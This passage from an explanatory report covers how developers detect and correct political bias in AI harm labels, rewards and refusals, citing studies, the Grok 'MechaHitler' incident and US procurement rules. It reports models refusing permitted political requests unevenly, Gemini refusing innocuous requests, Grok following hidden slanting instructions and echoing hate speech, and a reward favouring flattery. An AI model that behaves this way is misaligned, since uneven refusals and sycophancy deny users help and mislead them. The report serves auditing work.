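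The panel has to review both sides' items, including those marked harmless. Suppose labellers wrongly marked 50 of 1,000 harmless items as harmful on each side, so the error rates were equal. A panel that reviewed only the right-coded items would correct those 50 errors and leave the left with an error rate five percentage points higher. This mistake is easy to make after a public complaint, because complaints usually concern one side's content.

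Panels of AI models are cheaper than human ones. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, and that combining several models' votes improved the results further. But a model that reproduces human labels accurately may also reproduce their political slant. Models could label the obvious items and leave the disputed ones to people.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also recommends that people from the communities a post discusses help to label it, since they may draw the line between offence and hatred differently. To be even-handed, a developer that asks Muslims about posts on Islam should also ask evangelical Christians about posts on evangelical Christianity. However, reading abuse of their own group for hours is distressing for annotators, and the study warns against shifting moderation work onto the people the abuse harms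 most.

### Adding the missing half of a pair

New training examples can correct a model that has learned to treat one side's phrases as a sign of harm. Suppose 180 of the 200 training prompts containing "border security" are harmful, but only 20 of another 200 containing "refugee rights" are. Adding 160 harmless prompts about border security and 160 harmful ones about refugee rights, each containing the relevant phrase, would make half the prompts with each phrase harmful.

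Lowering the harmful share of border security prompts to 10% by adding only harmless ones would take 1,600 new prompts. That many harmless examples could make the model less cautious in general.

Someone has to judge each new item instead of copying the original's label, because a swap can change more than the viewpoint. If one chatbot writes all the harmless additions, the model may learn to treat that chatbot's style as a sign of harmlessness, and may still use political phrases as a shortcut when it judges ordinary users' requests.

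### Keeping disagreement in the data

Majority voting can turn a small difference in annotators' preferences into opposite labels. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer a refusal when a request is left-coded and 55% do when it is right-coded. A majority vote labels the first request "answer" and the second "refuse." If the developer keeps every vote instead, a reward model that fits the votes exactly scores refusal 0.2 points below the answer for the first request and 0.2 points above it for the second, so the asymmetry remains but is much smaller.

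*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further by letting the developer choose whose ratings count. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment for toxicity. The developer then fills 12 jury seats, for example with six liberals and six conservatives. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of the averages.

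Modelling individual annotators made the predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. A version given only the annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81, and the full system was off by 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling how annotators differed from others in the same groups.

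The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which is useful in a political audit. Suppose the six liberals would rate a comment 1.4 on average and the six conservatives 0.5. The jury's average is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 for "toxic". Replacing one conservative with a liberal raises it to 1.03. When replacing one juror changes the verdict, the developer should send the item to human reviewers or clarify the rule.

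Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design such juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had already disagreed about. This result is only weak evidence about the effect of political balance, because the juries had far larger shares of non-white and non-binary people than the original pool of annotators but nearly the same shares of liberals and conservatives.

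Jury learning also makes it easier to choose a verdict by choosing the jurors. Three of the moderators decided how much representation to give a group partly by whether they expected it to agree with other groups about what is toxic. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They suggest publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders challenge it, as lawyers can challenge the removal of jurors in US courts.

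The method needs many annotators and personal information about each of them that could leak. A company might also blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility. A simulated jury can't deliberate, so it leaves out how hearing an argument might change jurors' minds.

### Seeing and changing what the reward favours

A developer can't easily see why an ordinary reward model scored one response higher than another. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from separate parts. They started with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 specific criteria. A grader scores each response on the criteria that are relevant to the experiments, 89 in all, and the reward is a weighted sum:

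reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Here, s is a response's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. The researchers had a language model rank sample responses according to the constitution, then chose the weights that best predicted the model's rankings.

This could help with uneven refusals. Suppose, for example, that completing the request has a weight of 0.5 and avoiding sensitive subjects has a weight of 0.9, and that the grader treats a speech for less immigration as sensitive but not a speech for more immigration. Refusing the first request then earns 0.9 and answering it earns 0.5, so training favours refusal. For the second request, refusing earns 0 and answering earns 0.5. If the developer sets the weight for avoiding sensitive subjects to zero, answering earns 0.5 more than refusing in both cases. With an ordinary reward model, the developer would see only that refusals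 scored higher for one side.

Gaebler and colleagues changed the political lean of three models in a similar way. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, then trained each model on the sample responses that scored highest. The data were 2,000 questions on 25 US political topics. All three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. Across the full range of weights, the models' political leans varied about as much as those of existing chatbots, and two of the models matched or went beyond the chatbots at both ends of the political range.

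That control is impressive, but someone who wants a slant could use it equally well. It also changes which arguments a model makes rather than whose requests it refuses. The researchers' method for flattery and discrimination suits an audit better. The grader compares a response with new responses to an altered prompt, such as one without the user's opinion, and scores how much the substance changes. A developer could do the same with prompts that swap the viewpoint.

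Visible weights can expose unintended mistakes. Claude's constitution discourages flattery, yet the weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings slightly rewarded it. Penalising flattery made all three models less likely to rate the same text differently depending on whether the user liked it.

The researchers also corrupted some preference labels to favour stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The discrimination criterion penalises unequal treatment but can't record which group benefits, so the biased labels had few ways to affect the reward. Political bias might be harder to block, because liberal and conservative argument each have their own criterion.

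Changing one weight can also affect other behaviour. A higher weight on helpfulness made the models more harmful and some of their answers more liberal. Developers can't control behaviour that no criterion covers, and the results depend on accurate grading. The researchers selected good responses from a fixed set, so they didn't test whether a model would learn to exploit the criteria under stronger training.

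### Political Consistency Training

In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, published *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The paper describes Political Consistency Training, a method that trains a model to treat the two sides alike.

The researchers test it on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask a model to describe each topic as good, bad, right or wrong, using five forms of request, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. An AI judge then scores the responses on two measures:

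- Sentiment Consistency compares the two responses in a pair for differences in rhetoric, such as adding caveats to only one side or calling one side's sources "respected" and the other's "partisan". The judge has a list of 38 such techniques.
- Helpfulness Consistency rates how directly and fully each response does what the user asked.

A model can do well on sentiment or helpfulness alone without being fair and useful. If it hedges everything, its responses will match but help nobody. Claude 3 Opus came close to this, with 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that enthusiastically accepts whatever each request implies will score well on helpfulness while using slanted rhetoric.

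The second measure's name is misleading because the judge scores each response separately and the researchers average the results. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helps both. An auditor looking for uneven refusals still has to compare the two sides directly.

#### The reward

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept about 500 with a clear left–right divide, and the researchers used them to make roughly 1,000 training prompts of two kinds.

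Half of the prompts ask how good or bad a particular position or person is. A judge rates each response from 0 (a refusal or extreme hedging) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help). The reward rises from −4 for the lowest rating to 2 for the highest.

The other half simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the model's response between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint. It also rates helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two values:

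| Response | Value for balance | Value for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, with real substance | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with real substance | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| At the midpoint but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| As slanted as an anchor, with real substance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or useless | Any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the values means a useless response earns nothing for balance. A balanced, substantive answer earns three times as much as a balanced but evasive one.

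#### The results

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with leading models of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 was the judge for these scores:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
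| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These are large gains from about 1,000 prompts that nobody had to label by hand. The trained model also had the highest average score under three other judges. Its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge, so a lot of its rhetoric was still uneven even under the most favorable judge.

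Training worked better than instructions. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website raised its sentiment score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed.

Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which uses quite different requests, provides the best evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with its judge. Qwen3-14B's even-handedness on the test rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to 0%.

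The training also affected other behaviour. The researchers estimated how the model trades off the lives of people with different politics. Before training, the value it placed on their lives differed from the value it placed on moderates' lives by a factor of about 28 on average. After training, the factor was about 5. The model's policy preferences also moved towards the centre of US politics, which might be welcome but wasn't the purpose of the training.

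#### The limits

The method treats the midpoint between two slanted answers as balanced. On a topic such as vaccine safety, where one side is more often wrong, the midpoint may be less accurate than one of the answers. The researchers say their method does not change consensus positions, but the reward contains no separate check for accuracy. They also concede that the midpoint may not be the position most people would accept, and suggest using the views of a citizens' assembly instead.

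The midpoint also depends on the model that writes the anchors. The researchers tested four models and found that only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 97.6% of Gemini's. If a model wrote a strong left-wing anchor and a weak right-wing one, the midpoint would lean left, and the trained model would learn to treat that lean as balanced. The researchers haven't tried anchors written by people.

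Most of the topics are American, and some of the test pairs are poorly matched. In one pair, a model has to explain how good systemic racism is and how good rugged individualism is, and a fair model could reasonably be less enthusiastic about the first. The method also covers only single requests, so it could miss a bias that develops over a conversation.

Finally, the reward discourages refusal on every prompt of the first kind. That makes sense for questions about tax policy, but a developer using the method would need to confirm that the model still refuses threats and other clearly harmful requests. The published tests concern political bias and don't show whether it does.

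### Corrections that add a new bias

A correction is legitimate only if someone can justify each changed label using the harm rule, without mentioning the totals for each side. Label quotas fail this test because they require wrong labels whenever the two sides break the rule at different rates.

Relaxing the rule for threats would be worse. Suppose 60 left-coded posts in a data set contain death threats and 20 right-coded posts do. Relabelling 40 of the left-coded threats as harmless would make the numbers equal, but the model would learn to help with left-coded threats.

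Suppressing true statements can also make a model look balanced. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and that the company reversed it.

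That instruction was also hidden until users asked about it, which is a separate fault. A developer may decide to slant a model, but outsiders can't judge the result if the developer calls it a correction and doesn't disclose the slant. A slant can also arise without such an instruction. In July 2025, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that xAI added an instruction telling the model to rely on independent analysis instead.

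### How Grok overcorrected

Grok's behaviour in July 2025 is the best-documented case of a political correction going wrong. xAI changed Grok after several of its answers frustrated Musk and his supporters. One answer was that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The answer was correct, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public.

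Musk then asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that the replies included Holocaust denial, and Czopek lists others, such as a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Neither report shows that xAI trained Grok on these replies. But collecting material this way would have been a poor correction, because the people who replied weren't a balanced panel and weren't checking anything against a rule.

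Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. That day, xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

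The company later gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. In the apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

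xAI tested the instructions to find the lines responsible and named three, which Willison quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way. The company said that together they made Grok reinforce whatever users had already written, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

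This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Axios quotes a Grok post that repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood on 5 July, two days before the faulty update. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published history of instructions, so outsiders who relied on that history could not have found the problem.

This episode is weak evidence about relabelling, because nobody in it relabelled training data. But it shows the danger of responding to complaints about particular answers with a general instruction. A narrower response would have been to ask matched questions about violence by each side, check the answers against the evidence, and change only the wrong ones, which would have left Grok's answer about political violence as it was.

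Google had overcorrected in a different direction a year earlier. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show people of various ethnicities when a user asked for a picture of, for example, football players. The tuning didn't allow for requests where variety was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Gemini also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while working on a fix. Testing both general requests and requests for a specific group or period would probably have caught both problems.

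### Checking the corrected model

The recheck should use new pairs, because a model can learn to treat familiar pairs alike without changing how it treats anything else. Someone who hasn't seen the pairs used in the correction should write the new ones, with different wording and some new topics.

To pass, the corrected model must show no significant gap, and the 95% interval must also exclude a gap of five points, the threshold set in advance. The second condition is needed because a small test rarely finds a significant gap. Suppose the model refuses only the right-coded request in 22 of 400 new pairs and only the left-coded one in 18. The gap is 1 point, and the interval runs from about −2 to 4, so the correction passes. With 6 and 5 such pairs out of 100, the gap is still 1 point, but the interval runs from about −5.5 to 7.5. The developer would need to test more pairs before saying the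 problem was gone.

The judge should not be a model that helped train or correct the chatbot. The consistency study followed this rule, and the 16-point spread in its sentiment scores shows why two or three judges are better than one. People from both political sides should also grade a sample.

The developer also has to confirm that the model still refuses clearly harmful requests, by sending the same set of them to the old and new versions. Suppose the old version refused 990 of 1,000 such requests and the new one refuses 975. The new version answers 18 that the old one refused, and refuses 3 that the old one answered. Although the drop is only 1.5 points, chance would produce a split as uneven as 18 to 3 only about once in 700 tests. Someone should read the 18 responses, because they may all concern the same kind of threat.

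The harmful requests should come from both political sides, and some should appear in the middle of hostile conversations. Grok's failures depended partly on the posts it was answering, so testing it only with isolated harmful requests might have missed them. The developer should also repeat the checks whenever it changes the hidden instructions, even if the model stays the same.

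## Who may set the standard and what must be disclosed

A developer needs a standard of harm to correct its labels, and somebody has to choose that standard. The choice matters most for the harm rule, because labellers who apply the rule carefully will reproduce any slant in it.

### Four candidates

The developer usually sets the standard, because annotators need a rule before they can label anything. The developer also knows the system best, and customers who dislike its rule can try a competitor's product. But the developer is not elected, and a company that writes its own standard can write it so that a slant doesn't count as one. OpenAI's evaluation, for example, doesn't treat a refusal as biased if the company's own rules justify it.

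If users set the standard, no single view has to win. xAI states that it aims to "maximize" user control, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. User control works well for a chatbot's tone or which side of a debate it argues, but badly for threats, because the person who wants a threat written isn't the person who receives it. The developer also has to label the training data before any user can choose a standard.

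An elected government has a better claim than a company to speak for the public, and it can force companies to disclose what they would rather keep private. But a government is a party to many of the disputes the standard has to settle, and the next government may want a different standard.

In July 2026, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), proposed treating it as deception when a company distorts its system's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. A company could keep its slant by admitting it, but the agency would have to decide which outputs consumers reasonably expect. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that this would make the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", in violation of the First Amendment. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) adds that all but one of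 the agency's examples are hypothetical.

A representative public panel includes both sides, which is why the standard adopted earlier has one review each clause. But its members may lack expertise, and whoever drafts the options can steer them. Its majority may also overlook small groups, and a chatbot sold in 50 countries serves 50 different publics. A small panel also can't measure support precisely. If 28 of a panel's 50 left-leaning members accept a clause, support is 56% with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the result doesn't establish that most left-leaning people accept it. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 380 people on each side.

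The candidates could share the work. The developer would draft the rule, the panel would accept or reject each clause, and the government would require disclosure. Users would choose the viewpoint of the content they request, within the limits of the rule. The developer should promise beforehand to follow the panel's verdicts or explain publicly why it won't, because otherwise it could follow only the verdicts it likes.

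### The US federal rules

The US government has set a standard for the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, and the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it on 11 December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum known as M-26-04, quotes the order's two principles:

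- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them.

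Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires two years after its issue date unless the budget office decides otherwise. It covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. It sets two levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; a way to report outputs that break the principles |
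| Enhanced, if the agency wants more | Hidden instructions; the types of output that safety filters restrict; any training done abroad; changes made to comply with other governments' rules; bias tests and their methods, such as prompt pairs on political topics; changes made by resellers |

The enhanced level includes prompt pairs, which are matched pairs of requests, so it could reveal uneven refusals. But neither level lists harm labels among the items to disclose. A data card might summarise them, but a vendor can meet the minimum with a model card instead. An agency could therefore receive every listed document and still not know whether annotators had marked "Democrats are dishonest" as harmful and passed "Republicans are dishonest".

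The word "intentionally" leaves a further gap. A slant that comes from the annotator pool, the voting rule or the base model is usually unintended, so the ban on encoding judgements doesn't clearly cover it. The broader demand for neutrality might, although "manipulate" also suggests intent. If a developer learns of a slant from an audit and leaves the labels unchanged, the slant looks more intentional, which unfortunately gives a cautious developer a reason not to commission the audit.

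### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

The Department of Energy adopted a stricter test. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026), contains a clause requiring that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A slant can be systematic without being intentional, so this wording covers slant that annotators introduce by accident.

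Vendors must also test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and repeat the tests every year unless the department sets another schedule. They must fix material bias at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The department can see the methods and outcomes of the tests on request, as well as a summary. However, the clause doesn't require separate results for each topic, so the documents might not show a large gap on one of them. It also doesn't cover management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

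The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a neutrality clause whose only example of an ideological dogma was "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Because that example is left-coded, the clause has a rule asymmetry of its own.

The draft also said that systems must not refuse government requests on the basis of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but added that this did not require retraining or any change to a model's weights. The rule might therefore have removed a filter outside the model while leaving the refusals the model had learned from harm labels. The government could also have tested systems with benchmarks that it had no duty to disclose. Secret tests are harder to game, but a vendor that fails one can't check whether it was fair.

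GSA revised the clause in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version kept the two principles but dropped the reference to diversity. It also required GSA to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for violating the principles. The government also had to disclose enough for the vendor to understand its finding.

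Supporters argue mainly from the government's position as a buyer. Vought presents the principles as a way to get reliable outputs, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* endorsed GSA's wider aims, including data protection and human oversight. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in August. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA then issued rules, effective 19 October, that included some changes industry groups had requested. Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

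### Governments that restrict criticism

Some governments want chatbots to favour their views. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". One country's laws against criticising leaders may also affect chatbots in countries without such laws.

The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six companies. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Seven requests, each repeated five times, named four leaders or institutions in each place. This produced 13,524 usable responses, with these refusal rates:

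| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification or satirical depiction of violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first gap was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% interval is wide (2.75 to 27), partly because the study covered only ten places.

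Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. It sometimes gave as its reason that it didn't make such material about any political leader, although it wrote the flyers against Trump and Charles.

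The Board suggests that protesters in Brisbane might be refused help, but its flyer request is a weak test of that claim. The request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but the prompt never mentioned Brisbane, and a model doesn't normally see a user's internet address. Adding "I live in Brisbane" would have tested the claim directly.

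Concern for users' safety also appears in the models' opinions. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, they mentioned risk in 57% of their rationales, compared with 12% for permissive places. Safety is a less convincing explanation for Taiwan, which had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks even though it strongly protects free speech. The models may have learned to treat topics related to China as sensitive.

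The Board could not determine the cause of these refusals, which may have arisen without anyone ordering them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a separate study in *Nature* of models trained on text that governments had influenced. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. M-26-04's enhanced level suggests that vendors disclose the changes they make to satisfy foreign regulators, but this would not reveal influence that came through the training text.

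### Separating safety from censorship

A model may refuse to discuss a political subject because the request is harmful or because it avoids the subject itself. In November 2025, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from posts that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries, and half came from prompts about subjects censored in China, which a model adapted to other countries. GPT-4o then reduced each prompt to its topics and put them into a harmless question, "Can you answer questions about …?" The researchers counted a refusal to answer this question as censorship.

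The seven models refused between 20% and 63% of the original prompts, but most refused fewer than 8% of the harmless versions. The highest refusal rate on the harmless versions, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, is unreliable because the researchers excluded the 87% of that model's replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

DeepSeek made R1 Distill Llama 70B by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1 model. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.9% of the harmless questions, and DeepSeek's version refused 11.8%. The extra refusals may have come from the training answers, although the study wasn't designed to test this. Yadav and colleagues associate most of the DeepSeek model's refusals with censorship, but it refused less than half as many of the harmless questions as it did of the questions in their original form (25.8%).

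The method can err in both directions. A model can agree to answer questions about Tibet and then refuse every one of them. It can also refuse the harmless version because it has learned to associate a word with harm, without any government involvement. "Censorship" is therefore too strong a word for what the test detects. But the harmless question is easy to add to any set of matched requests, and if a model refuses one side's topics even in that form, the severity of the request can't be the reason.

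### What an audit report should disclose

Whoever sets the standard, people who dislike the result will suspect the auditor. A report should give them enough to find the auditor's mistakes:

| Subject | What to publish | What a critic can then check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The full text labellers used, with dated versions, and the standard of equal treatment fixed in advance | Whether the auditor changed the definition after seeing results |
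| The pairs | Both versions of each pair, including disputed ones, and the settings used to test the model | Whether the versions match, and whether a new test gives the same result |
| The annotator pool | Numbers by political side and country, how the auditor recruited people, and whom it removed | Whether one side dominated |
| The judges | Model versions, instructions, and error rates against human reviewers for each side | Whether the grader missed more errors on one side |
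| The results | For each topic, how many pairs had both versions marked, only the left-coded one, only the right-coded one, or neither | Whether an average hides opposite gaps |
| The money | Who paid, who saw drafts, and who could block publication | Whether anyone with an interest could shape the findings |

The counts matter more than any summary score. Suppose a report shows that, in 20 pairs on immigration, labellers marked only the right-coded version as harmful nine times and never marked only the left-coded version. A critic can calculate that nine fair coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 256 tries, then read the nine pairs and decide whether the two versions really matched.

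Full publication has two risks. Details about a small pool can identify its members, so the auditor should merge very small groups. Developers can also train on published pairs, so the auditor can hold some back for later tests and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code computed from the text. When the auditor releases those pairs, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered them.

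The Oversight Board's study is a good model for much of this. It gives the exact prompts, the model versions, the definition of refusal for each request and the number of requests that failed for technical reasons. Two people independently checked each of 390 responses, and the automatic classifier matched the agreed human labels 97% of the time. The Board also discloses that Meta funds it through a trust that Meta doesn't control, that Meta had no role in the research, and that the Board commissioned an outside review. Readers who suspect favouritism can check the result for Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which refused none of the flyers and limericks about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones.
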